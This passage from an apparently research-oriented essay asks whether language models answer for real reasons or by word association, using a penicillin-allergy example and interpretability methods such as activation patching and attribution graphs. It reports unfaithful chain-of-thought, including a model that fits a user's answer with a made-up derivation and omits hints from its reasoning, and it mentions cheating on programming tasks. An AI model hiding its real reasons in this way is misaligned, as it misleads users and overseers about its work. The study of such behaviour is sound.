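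In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found evidence in models' internal activity that the models had often determined the answer before they began to write their reasoning. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used similar methods to identify reasoning that rationalised a hint, in some cases before the model had written any of it. But an early decision can still be made for a good reason, as when a pharmacist refuses to dispense a drug as soon as she sees that the patient is allergic to it.

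Lindsey and colleagues call their example somewhat artificial, and they couldn't trace why the model used the hint at all. The model may have used it because the user might well have been right.

### Can a hint be a reason?

A professor's opinion about the answer is testimony, and people learn much of what they know from testimony, although hint experiments usually treat the hint as a contaminant. Suppose a model gives option (A) a probability of 30%, (B) 40%, (C) 20% and (D) 10%. A professor who is right 80% of the time on such questions, and whose mistakes fall evenly on the other options, recommends (A). By Bayes' theorem, the probability of (A) should rise to about 84%, so the model should switch its answer from (B) to (A).

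Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, take the opposite approach to users' opinions. They propose training models to give equivalent answers to prompts that differ only in the user's preference, and they include shifts towards a user's stated beliefs among the failures that need correcting. This is right for preferences, since wanting an answer to be true is no evidence that it is. But a user who has worked out a sum by hand has some evidence about the result, and a model that must never respond to such evidence can't learn from its users.

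Most of the other hints are evidence too, most obviously the answer key. The visual marker is a black square beside the correct option in ten worked examples, so a model has inductive grounds for choosing the marked option in the next question. Leaked grading code shows which answer will earn credit, though a model may have good moral reasons not to use it. The weakest hint is perhaps the model's own supposed earlier answer, which came with an instruction not to anchor on it.

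Redwood Research's results fit the idea that models weigh hints as evidence. The models followed wrong hints less often than correct ones, and nearly all followed wrong hints more often on harder questions, where they presumably had less confidence in their own answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost ignored a user's wrong opinion but often followed leaked grading code. However, models sometimes correct their own mistakes when asked again, which makes correct hints look more influential than they are. The results also fit a simple pull towards whichever letter the hint mentions, if that pull is too weak to overcome a confident answer.

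If the model does treat the professor's word as evidence, the hint influences the answer in the right way, so it is a functional reason for the answer and its role is not deviant. The fault is that the written reasoning omits this reason and gives others instead. In the penicillin case, by contrast, the written reasoning includes the allergy, and any fault lies in how the allergy led to the refusal.

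Concealing the reason for an answer can still harm the user. In the trigonometry case, the user already had a result and could reasonably take the model's calculation as an independent check. But the model returned the user's answer with a made-up derivation, so the user seems to have two pieces of evidence when there is only one. An honest model could have replied that it couldn't calculate the cosine and was relying on the user's figure.

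Testimony may also explain why models acknowledge wrong hints more often. Young cites an even larger difference in an experiment with logic puzzles, where DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model can usually find a good argument for a correct answer without mentioning the hint, but when the hinted answer is wrong, the hint may be the best support available.

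Young also found, by counting keywords, that models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of their answers. Young takes this to suggest that models suppress what they have recognised. Answers may omit the hint partly because they are shorter than the reasoning, but a user who reads only the answer is still misled.

### Through the reasoning or around it

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, propose a way to measure faithfulness without planting a hint. Information can get from the prompt *P* to the answer *A* through the chain of thought *C*, or it can bypass the chain of thought. They count reasoning as faithful if it meets three requirements:

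- Sufficiency: *H*(*A* | *C*) is low, meaning that little uncertainty about the answer remains for someone who has read the reasoning.
- Completeness: *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) is close to zero, meaning that the prompt gives almost no further information about the answer once we know the reasoning.
- Necessity: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

To estimate the first, they measure how uncertain another model is about the answer after reading only the reasoning. For the other two, they calculate how sensitive the answer is to a tiny change in each token. If *g*<sub>t</sub> is the sensitivity to token *t*, the reasoning's share of the influence is:

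sum of *g*<sub>t</sub> over the reasoning / sum of *g*<sub>t</sub> over the prompt, reasoning and answer

A large share for the reasoning suggests that the model relies on it, and a large share for the prompt suggests a shortcut.

Jia and colleagues checked these measures on two models that had changed their answers after a hint. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases, and a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 in 54.3%. The measures of uncertainty and sensitivity correctly ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful. Another measure, which compared the answer's probabilities with and without access to the reasoning, ranked them in the wrong order. But with only two models, a measure unrelated to faithfulness would have a 50% chance of ranking them correctly.

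These measures can show that a model ignored its written reasoning, but they can't show that it reasoned well. The trigonometry case would probably meet all three requirements. Anyone who reads that the cosine is 0.8 and that the next step is to multiply by 5 can predict the answer, reading the prompt as well would not improve the prediction, and a different number would lead to a different answer. All the information passes through the written reasoning, including the hint, which the model presents as a cosine.

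In the penicillin case, the word "allergic" might likewise lead the model to write a sound medical argument, which then determines the advice. The measures would score this model well, because the association has its effect before the argument begins. They could score a model worse if it combined the facts correctly while reading the note and its advice depended little on what it wrote afterwards.

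Jia and colleagues also use this approach in training. One of their methods stops the answer from drawing directly on the prompt during parameter updates, which encourages the model to put whatever it uses into the reasoning. They report that this kind of training made cheating on programming tasks more visible. This is useful when the model writes down the shortcut itself, such as copying the expected test results into its code. But a model that refuses drugs because of the word "allergic" could satisfy the same training by writing out the medical argument before it answers.

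## Which tests separate a reason from a mere influence?

A model that advises against amoxicillin may be responding to the facts of the patient's allergy or to the word "allergic", and it can write the same medical argument in either case. To find out which it is responding to, we can rewrite the patient's note so that the word and the facts support different advice, and see which advice the model gives.

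Suppose we test two hypothetical models on the penicillin case, taking 100 samples for each prompt. In this invented example, each model advises against the drug 96 times when the note includes the line "allergic to penicillin" and 4 times when it doesn't. We stipulate that Model A combines the facts about the patient and the drug, with occasional mistakes, while Model B has learned to advise against drugs when words like "allergic" appear. Deleting the line results in 92 fewer warnings from each model, so we can't tell them apart by deleting it.

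The table adds six more versions and shows how often each model advises against the drug.

| Version | Right advice | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original note, "allergic to penicillin" | Avoid | 96 | 96 |
| Line deleted | Approve | 4 | 4 |
| The patient in the next bed has the allergy | Approve | 7 | 88 |
| "Not allergic to penicillin" | Approve | 5 | 81 |
| Allergy described without the usual words | Avoid | 91 | 12 |
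| Doctor asks about doxycycline instead | Approve | 6 | 93 |
| Later testing has ruled the allergy out | Approve | 11 | 90 |
| Line moved to the middle of a long note | Avoid | 85 | 78 |

With 100 samples per prompt, the standard error of the difference between two counts is at most about 7. Chance can't explain most of the gaps between the models, but it could explain the one in the last row.

### Another patient, another drug

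A model that refuses amoxicillin because the patient is allergic should approve it when only the patient in the next bed is allergic. If the model merely associates the word "allergic" with refusal, it should still refuse, much as Henry's koalas affected the answer about Michael's dinner. But a careful model might also refuse, because a remark about somebody else's allergy could mean that a nurse has mixed up the records. We can make this less likely by giving the remark a purpose, such as warning against swapping the two patients' medicines. A pass can also mislead, since a model might react to the phrase "the patient is allergic" without considering the drug.

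Asking the model about doxycycline, an antibiotic unrelated to penicillin, tests whether its answer depends on which drug is proposed. If the model uses the penicillin allergy as a reason, it should approve doxycycline, but if the allergy affects the answer only by association, it should refuse. We should also ask about doxycycline with no allergy in the note, because a refusal then must have some other cause.

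The choice of drug matters. Cephalosporins are antibiotics related to penicillin, and *De-Labeling of Penicillin Allergy in the Emergency Department* puts the rate of cross-reaction between the two at only 1% to 3%. A model that refused a cephalosporin might be overestimating that risk, in which case the allergy would be its reason for refusing, though a weak one.

Asking about one drug at a time also helps, because when a model chooses between several options, an irrelevant fact can count against one of them by making another more attractive. In *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026), removing irrelevant information about a patient's skin could move a model away from skin and allergic conditions and back towards a hernia.

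### Saying "not"

The line "not allergic to penicillin" keeps the alarming word "allergic" but negates it. If refusals depend on what the line means, they should fall to about the rate seen without it, but if they depend on the word alone, they should stay high.

Negating a prompt can expose an association that researchers know is there. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) describes models edited to give the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue as English. The edited models also confidently completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". The editing had apparently linked her name to the word "English", largely regardless of the words in between.

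But models without such edits also have trouble with "not". Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model answered the first question correctly, it gave the same answer to the second in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. The open models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident of it.

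This result doesn't show that these models had no reason to answer "Madrid" the first time. The second question is strange, and a reader might take "not" for a typo. A note containing "not allergic to penicillin" is much more ordinary, so models may handle it better. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), models that scored above 90% overall generally handled negation well, with some exceptions.

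A model may also tend to say no. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 models moral dilemmas with proposals of the form "They should do it" or "They should not do it". Four small open models disagreed with about 76% of the first kind and 77% of the second. A habit of rejecting whatever the prompt proposes would produce these figures, but the models appear to have reversed their moral views if we count disagreement with "should not" as support for the action. In the penicillin case, we can check for this habit by asking both whether amoxicillin is suitable and whether the patient should avoid it.

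### The same allergy in other words

We can also describe the allergy without using the word "allergic". The note might say that the patient came out in hives and struggled to breathe soon after taking penicillin. If the model treats the allergy as a reason, it should still refuse the drug, but if it only associates the word "allergic" with refusal, it should approve it. We should test several descriptions, because the model may also associate "hives" with refusal. Approval could also mean that the model hasn't learned that these symptoms suggest an allergy.

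An edit that changes a fact also changes the wording, and the wording alone can change an answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. It changed 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence in each question, so the first result gives little evidence that gender itself affected the answers.

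They recommend comparing each edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same amount of text. With this comparison, only 5 of 120 tests on an earlier medical dataset showed a significant effect of the patient's gender or the style of writing. The method can still detect real effects: it found clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies. It resembles the excess measure for judges but uses rewording, not repetition, as the baseline. In the penicillin case, changing "allergic to penicillin" to "has a penicillin allergy" should leave the number of refusals near 96. If it fell to 60, changes of that size elsewhere in the table would be much weaker evidence of a real effect.

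### When the allergy no longer counts

The most demanding version leaves "allergic to penicillin" in the note but adds that a specialist has since given the patient a test dose and ruled the allergy out. This situation is realistic. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* reports that about 10% of hospital inpatients have a penicillin allergy on their record, but formal evaluation confirms fewer than 1% as allergic.

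The test result is an undercutting defeater because the record still lists an allergy, but that entry no longer supports refusing the drug. *ArgGYM* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of reasoning, distinguishes undercutting an argument from undermining it (attacking a premise) and rebutting it (attacking the conclusion). If the premise is that the patient is allergic, and not just that the record lists an allergy, the test result undermines the argument instead. Either way, Blake-Turner's account of treating something as a reason implies that a model that treats the allergy as a reason should stop refusing. A model that only associates allergies with refusal might refuse even more often, because the update mentions allergies again.

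A refusal could also come from caution about the test's reliability. An approval is harder to interpret than it looks, because many models abandon a conclusion whenever they lose one reason for it.

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, told ten open models to choose whichever candidate had priority or, if none did, the one with the highest score. In one example, B has both priority and the highest score. After the model answers, the researchers withdraw B's priority, but B remains the right choice. Without written reasoning, the models were right in only 46.7% of such cases, compared with 93.1% when the withdrawal made a different candidate the right choice. Brief reasoning raised accuracy from 46.7% to 74.5% in the cases where the right choice stayed the same.

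When a test shows that a patient's supposed allergy was a mistake, a model might approve amoxicillin without reconsidering the case. To check, we can add a second reason to refuse, such as glandular fever, in which amoxicillin often causes a rash. A model that weighs the remaining facts will still advise against the drug after the test rules out the allergy.

### Moving the line

Moving the line changes neither the word nor the facts, so a model should keep refusing on either route. Refusals may still fall, either because the model overlooks the allergy or because a word further from the question has less influence. This version therefore does little to separate Model A from Model B, but it shows how much of a poor result in other versions might come from careless reading.

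*RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to choose prescriptions from long hospital records and found that they sometimes read carelessly. GPT-5.4, for example, chose the blood thinner enoxaparin for a patient with a documented allergy to heparin, a closely related drug. Repeating the allergy list at the end of the prompt corrected 85.4% of the errors in which a model had ignored an allergy. The models seem to have known how to handle the allergies once they noticed them. But the repetition also put more allergy words near the question, which would also increase refusals through association. Repeating another patient's allergies there instead would help to separate the two explanations.

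### Real models and real prescribing rules

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) published the closest study to these tests, *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*. They collected prescribing rules that apply only to certain patients, such as those who are pregnant or have poor kidney function. They then wrote pairs of cases in which changing the patient's details changed whether a rule applied.

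On average, 28 models chose correctly in 57.7% of cases where a warning applied, but in only 37.1% of cases where it no longer did. The average model got both cases right in 20% of the pairs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both right in 48.3%, and was slightly more accurate when the warning no longer applied than when it did.

In cases where a drug warning no longer applied, 85.6% of incorrect responses mentioned the changed information, and 69.8% kept the same choice of drugs anyway. Under one rule, for example, older adults need a lower dose of the painkiller tramadol if their creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, is below 30. The medical model Lingshu-32B noted that the patient's clearance was 52 and correctly concluded that none of the listed drugs needed a lower dose. It then wrote that moderate kidney impairment calls for a lower dose of tramadol, and chose tramadol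 as its answer.

This looks like Model B, where an association between tramadol and kidney trouble overrides the number in the note. But the model may have believed that the rule also covers moderate impairment. In that case, the patient's kidney function would be its reason, and its mistake would be about the threshold.

The format of the questions may also exaggerate the problem. When a warning no longer applies, the right answer is sometimes "None of the above", but asking which drug needs a lower dose suggests that one of them does. A model biased against choosing "None of the above" would appear unable to drop warnings. Asking about each drug separately would avoid this. Even so, the study is much better evidence than a deletion test, because it checks whether models respond to the conditions that make a warning relevant.

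### What a single failure shows

A model that fails one version may have misread the note or may hold a false belief about the drug. People also make mistakes when a single word changes. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) tested 142 people and 46 models on short problems about everyday events. Both groups did well when asked what happens to soup on a stove after someone turns on the stove, but much worse when the soup was on a table, where the stove shouldn't warm it. People were right 71% of the time overall, and a second group of people often repeated a mistake when they saw the same problem again, so inattention doesn't fully explain the errors.

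Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that everyday reasoning relies heavily on pattern-matching in both people and models. That may be right, but people who expect soup on a hot stove to get warmer still seem to have a reason to expect it. One failure is weak evidence that an earlier success was deviant. Model B's results are stronger evidence because it fails in almost every version where the word and the facts support different answers.

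Some failures can't be due to misreading. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) gave nine models sets of general rules, followed by updates that confirmed or defeated a conclusion. Several models correctly said that an update weakened the conclusion but kept it anyway. But in the standard version, the models gave their verdict before assessing the update, so they may have recognised its importance only when asked.

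### Could stored answers pass?

Suppose the developers of a third model learn about the versions in our table and store the right answer to each one. The model then gets every version right without combining any facts about patients and drugs. The developers can do the same for any versions we add, so no finite number of correct answers can prove that the allergy is the reason for a model's advice.

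We can make stored answers less plausible by choosing the test cases at random. With 30 drugs, 30 possible allergies, 4 people who might have the allergy and 3 ways of describing its status, there are 10,800 possible notes. If stored answers cover 90% of them and the model is wrong on the rest, its chance of passing 50 notes chosen at random is:

0.9<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.005

That is about one in 200. But this is evidence only against stored answers that leave a substantial part of the range uncovered, and it provides no evidence about notes outside the range.

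Another method is to ask about invented things that the model has never read about. Sadhu and colleagues wrote their problems with invented words so that models couldn't answer from memorised facts. We could similarly tell a model that kelvorin is a dorane and that the patient is allergic to doranes, then ask whether kelvorin is safe. To answer many such questions reliably, the model would have to use what the prompt says about the drug and the patient.

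However, the model might combine facts about kelvorin because it has no other way to answer, and still rely on association for amoxicillin because that association is so familiar. *Explanationism about Freedom and Orthonomy* similarly distinguishes having an ability to respond to reasons from exercising it. A person can have the ability and still do the right thing by accident.

### Covariation or explanation?

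Philosophers disagree about whether responding to a reason consists in passing tests like these or is something the tests can only help us detect. Heering (2020), in *Actual Control*, calls the two positions modalism and explanationism. Modalists hold that an action responds to a reason when the two go together reliably across a range of possible situations. In Heering's formulation, a fact *p* has more than an accidental connection to a fact *q* if and only if:

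a sufficient proportion of the relevant situations in which *p* holds are also situations in which *q* holds.

Let *p* be the model's refusal and *q* the fact that the patient's allergy is a good reason to refuse. If the only relevant situations are the original note and the note without the line, *q* holds in 96 of each model's 100 refusals. If all eight versions in the table count, *q* holds in 272 of Model A's 305 refusals (89%) but only 186 of Model B's 542 (34%). Whether modalism separates the models therefore depends on which situations we treat as relevant.

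Explanationists hold that the reason must explain the actual response in a special way, whatever would have happened in other situations. Heering supports this view with two kinds of counterexample to modalism. In one kind, the connection is good but would have failed in other situations. *Explanationism about Freedom and Orthonomy* gives an example based on Frankfurt's work. Niklaas leaves his partner because he loves someone else. A rival has secretly put a chip in his brain that would have made him leave anyway, but the chip, like the dictator's second assassin, never has to act.

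In the other kind, what Heering calls a guardian angel makes an accidental connection look reliable. Suppose a hospital runs Model B together with a program that corrects any wrong medical advice. The combined system responds correctly to every version of the note. But on the original note, the program has nothing to correct, and the refusal still comes from Model B's reaction to the word "allergic".

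Heering proposes that a response and the reason for it must have a unified explanation, one that we can't split into separate explanations of why the agent acted and why there was reason to act. Applying this to Model B is not straightforward, because the patient's allergy is why the word is in the note, and so helps to explain both the refusal and why refusing was right. Heering could answer that refusing was right partly because amoxicillin is a penicillin, and that this fact plays no part in explaining what Model B did.

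Modalists can reply to the guardian angel by being more careful about what they test. Fischer and Ravizza (1998), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, ask whether an action comes from the agent's own mechanism and whether that mechanism responds to reasons. In the hospital case, the correcting program played no part in the refusal, so on this approach we should test Model B without it, and Model B then fails most of the versions. Explanationists may object that what a mechanism would have done in other cases can't explain what it did in this one. *Reasons Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* answers that responsiveness helps explain an action because it gives us information about the action's causal history. This seems right about Model A, since knowing that it would have approved the drug if the neighbour had been the allergic one tells us something about how it came to refuse.

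But it is hard to test the same mechanism when we don't know where one mechanism ends and another begins. A single network might contain both a crude association and the ability to combine facts. The association could produce the answer to ordinary notes, while the ability to combine facts produces the answer when a note says something unusual, such as that a neighbour has the allergy or that a test has ruled it out. Such a network would pass every version in the table and still refuse amoxicillin on the original note because of the word "allergic". We could discover this only by identifying which part of the network produced the original refusal.

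## Can looking inside the model settle the question?

Researchers can record every number a network calculates, change any of them and rerun the same prompt, which nobody can do with a human brain. So evidence about which part of a network produced a refusal may well be available, provided we know what to look for.

In the penicillin case, some state inside the model would have to represent the premise that this patient is allergic to penicillin. It should change when the note says somebody else has the allergy, even if the word "allergic" stays. Another state would have to represent how the premise bears on the question, for example by being active only when the proposed drug belongs to the group the patient must avoid. This second state must depend on the allergy and the drug together, but it needn't be a thought that one claim supports another.

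The allergy would also have to affect the advice through both states. If we changed the first, both the second and the advice should change. If we changed the first but held the second fixed, the advice should stay the same. Unlike McCain's direct causes, a functional reason can work through intermediate steps like these.

### Activation patching

An activation is one of the numbers that a network calculates as it processes a prompt. Activation patching tests what an activation does by replacing it with its value from another prompt. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe three runs:

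1. Run the model on the original prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on a second prompt that removes or changes the relevant information, and store those activations too.
3. Run one of the prompts again, but replace a chosen activation with its value from the other run and let the rest of the computation continue.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives the example of a model that should continue "The manager" with "is" and "The managers" with "are". If copying an activation from the plural prompt into the singular one makes "are" more likely, the activation affects the model's choice of verb. Copying the activation from the singular prompt into the plural one tests whether it is enough to bring back "is".

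For the penicillin case, we could pair the original note with one in which the patient in the next bed has the allergy. Both notes contain the word "allergic", so if copying an activation from the second run into the first turns the refusal into an approval, the activation must carry more than the presence of that word.

Switching an activation off is less informative. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave a small model ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right option by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz gave the 12 neurons the values they had on other capital questions, the preference hardly changed. Their values were nearly the same on every question, so there was no sign that they carried information about any particular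 capital, such as Paris, even though the model's preference depended on them.

### Attribution graphs and the Dallas case

Patching requires a guess about where to look, and attribution graphs help researchers make it. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, sets out the method. Lindsey and colleagues used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that made up a cosine value to fit a user's answer.

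A single neuron often plays several unrelated roles, so the researchers first train a replacement model that imitates the original using features, which are artificial neurons that are usually inactive and often stand for a recognisable concept. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how strongly each active feature influences the others and the next token, and add error terms wherever the replacement differs from the original. They then remove the weak connections and manually group features with similar meanings. The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and they test it by suppressing or activating the same features in that model.

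One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital, and these combine with the Texas features to promote "Austin".

The experiments on the original model largely agreed with the graph. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model complete the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

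The researchers then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. When they went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for other places, although those that weren't US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention.

This looks like the right kind of causal chain. The Texas state represents an intermediate conclusion that the prompt doesn't state, and it affects the answer together with what the question asks for. Replacing it changes the answer to the one that would be right if Dallas were in California. Peacocke and Bishop wanted a movement to follow the details of an intention in this way, which a movement caused by fright would not do.

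However, the graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses a shortcut as well as the two-step route. The swap suggests that the two-step route can overcome the shortcut, because the model answered "Sacramento" even though the prompt still mentioned Dallas. But suppressing a feature meant setting it to a negative multiple of its usual value, which may make "Austin" less likely than it would be if the Texas feature were just inactive. So we can't tell from the experiment how much of the original answer came from each route.

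The graph also takes the model's attention patterns as given, without explaining them. Attention moves information from one part of a text to another, so it probably links "allergic" to the right patient, and the graph could therefore omit the most important step in the penicillin case. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the method to explain attention patterns.

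### Two medical graphs

Lindsey and colleagues also tested the model on medical questions. In one, a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has high blood pressure, severe abdominal pain and mildly abnormal liver tests, and the model must name one other symptom to ask about. It suggests visual disturbances, a warning sign of preeclampsia, which is a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt never mentions preeclampsia, but features for it activate inside the model, mainly because of the pregnancy and the blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested decreased appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile ducts or gallbladder, the other diagnosis it had represented internally.

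The second graph is less clear. A man has fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model suggests asking about chest pain. This is an excellent question because chest pain would help distinguish a sudden blockage of blood to the heart from heart failure. The features for heart failure receive input from the swollen ankles and the breathlessness, as they should. But the features for the sudden blockage, which also promote "chest", receive only weak input from any of the symptoms. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model was comparing the two diagnoses. Its answer and written rationale are both sensible, so this may be a real case in which a good consideration didn't drive the model's answer, but the graph doesn't show whether it is.

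Such uncertainty is common. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. The model they studied, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was also small by 2024 standards.

### Causal abstraction

An attribution graph starts from the network and looks for an algorithm. Causal abstraction starts from an algorithm and asks whether the network carries it out. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate it with a puzzle about two pairs of objects. The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does, and no otherwise. A simple algorithm for the puzzle has two intermediate variables:

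- *B*<sub>1</sub> = 1 if the first two objects are the same, otherwise 0
- *B*<sub>2</sub> = 1 if the last two objects are the same, otherwise 0
- answer = yes if *B*<sub>1</sub> = *B*<sub>2</sub>, otherwise no

To find out whether a network uses this algorithm, researchers look for a state that corresponds to each variable. They then patch the state and check whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm's would. Suppose both pairs match, so the answer is yes. If we replace the state for *B*<sub>2</sub> with its value from a puzzle whose last two objects differ, the network should now answer no, although the objects in its prompt still match. In general, the algorithm *H* is an abstraction of the network *L* if, for every permitted intervention *i*:

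*τ*(Run(*L*<sub>i</sub>)) = Run(*H*<sub>ω(i)</sub>)

Here *ω* translates an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm, and *τ* translates the network's resulting state into the algorithm's. So it should make no difference whether we intervene and then translate, or translate and then intervene. A neural network trained on the puzzle passed this test only when the researchers looked for the variables in combinations of neurons rather than in separate groups.

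We could write a similar algorithm for the penicillin case:

- *G* = the group of drugs to which the patient is allergic
- *D* = the group to which the proposed drug belongs
- *M* = 1 if *G* = *D*, otherwise 0
- advice = avoid if *M* = 1, otherwise approve

Starting from the original note, we replace the state for *G* with its value from a note about a patient allergic to sulfonamides, a different group of antibiotics. The model should now approve amoxicillin. If we also replace the state for *D* with its value from a question about a sulfonamide, the model should advise against the drug again. A model that advises against the drug because of the word "allergic" would do so every time.

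### Information that the model doesn't use

Researchers often look for a state inside a model by training a probe, a simple program that predicts a fact from the model's activations. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how such work produced a rich catalogue of what activations contain, and warn that we need to be careful about what we conclude from it. A probe might show that a model's activations correctly encode whose allergy it is, even if the model then refuses because of the word.

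Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, found this gap between readable and used information in latent reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps in internal states instead of text. Earlier researchers had seen patterns in these "latent thoughts" that looked like a graph search, with more and more probability on the points that lead to the target. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in a control model with fixed placeholders in place of the latent thoughts.

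They then removed the latent thoughts. One model's accuracy on the graph puzzles barely changed, from 98.0% to 97.8%, but its accuracy on arithmetic problems fell from 35.7% to 7.7%. Removal alone isn't conclusive, because a model might use its latent thoughts when it has them and find another route when it doesn't. But patching gave a similar result. When the researchers replaced the puzzle with a different one but restored the original latent thoughts, the model did not recover its original answer. The main experiments show that a readable pattern can have almost no effect, but they used GPT-2 small, a very small model from 2019, so they don't tell us how often this happens in current models.

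### Causes that an intervention misses

Interventions can also fail to reveal a real cause. Mueller borrows an example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Taking away either rock changes nothing, because the other would still break the bottle. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet found a clear example of this in a large language model, where several causes usually add to an effect and each makes a measurable difference. Some networks also have backup components that take over only when researchers disable the main ones.

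Yavuz has since tested every combination of 12 neurons on questions with two steps. For one question, the model had to identify Simba as the main character of *The Lion King* before it could answer "Scar". Patching in activations from a question about the main character made three small models prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, either of two groups with no neurons in common could do this alone, so researchers who stopped after finding one group would have missed the other. Some of the effect came from disruption, because activations from an unrelated two-step question also weakened the preference for the right answer.

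We also have to test the whole chain, not just each link separately. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, the allergy might activate a state for danger, and that state might promote a refusal, without the allergy affecting whether the model refuses.

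### From one note to the next

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that many findings about the inside of models fail on new prompts because researchers claim more than their evidence supports. They distinguish three levels of evidence, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as an example. If some activations predict refusal, we can conclude only that refusal can be read from them. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusal under the conditions tested, but they may not be *the* mechanism, and changing them may not work against new attempts to trick the model. The third level concerns what would have happened on one prompt if an activation had been different, and this finding may not extend to other prompts.

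To find out why a model refused amoxicillin for one patient, we need evidence of the third kind. Joshi and colleagues consider most such claims unverifiable without more controlled data. We can rerun the model on the same note as often as we like, so the main difficulty seems to be knowing what the internal state we altered represented. A hospital deciding whether to use the model has a different problem, because it needs to know whether the finding holds for other patients and drugs.

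### When many algorithms fit

A match between a network and an algorithm tells us less if other algorithms would match equally well. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits, or subnetworks that perform a task, from five models that had to copy sequences of tokens. The circuits differed, even between repeated extractions under the same conditions, but they seemed to do the same computation. These differences are fairly harmless, because we care about how the facts bring about the advice, not which connections are involved.

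Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raise a more serious problem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm that gives the same answers if the translation between them can be as complicated as we like. They even achieved a perfect match with untrained language models with random parameters. A sufficiently complicated translation could therefore find our four-line algorithm in a network that gets every note right through separate associations.

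Allowing only simple translations, such as linear ones, avoids this result. But some networks may store information in more complicated forms, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that causal abstraction is all or nothing, which makes it hard to say that an algorithm explains part of what a network does.

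Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm even under a very contrived translation, but they deny that this explains much. A good explanation should predict what the network will do with new inputs. If a child solves the puzzle with shapes and faces using the simple algorithm, we expect the child to solve it with arrows too. We could likewise locate *G* and *D* using notes about penicillins and sulfonamides, then check whether the same translation works for other drugs.

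Passing this test would suggest that the model can combine the facts. To find out whether it did so on the original note, we still have to intervene while it processes that note.

### Where does the standard come from?

Even a complete and correct diagram of a network that contains both routes to a refusal would not label one as normal and the other as deviant. Both would consist of multiplication and addition. We prefer the route that compares the allergy with the drug because we know some pharmacology. Keil, who doubts that anyone can define deviance in advance, made a similar objection to leaving the problem to physiologists.

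The difficulty also affects what we say a state represents, as it did for the frog whose brain responds to bees as well as flies. Suppose a state in our model is active when either the patient or the patient in the next bed has an allergy. We could say that it represents the patient's allergy and is sometimes wrong, or that it represents an allergy somewhere in the note and is always right. The second description fits the network better, so we can call the state mistaken only if we prefer the less accurate description. Geiger and colleagues suggest that we might prefer it because it is simpler and predicts more, or because the larger system treats the response as an error and tends to correct it.

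Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* that the concepts in such explanations often come from the people explaining the model, who may mistake them for the model's own. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their simplified diagrams are partly subjective.

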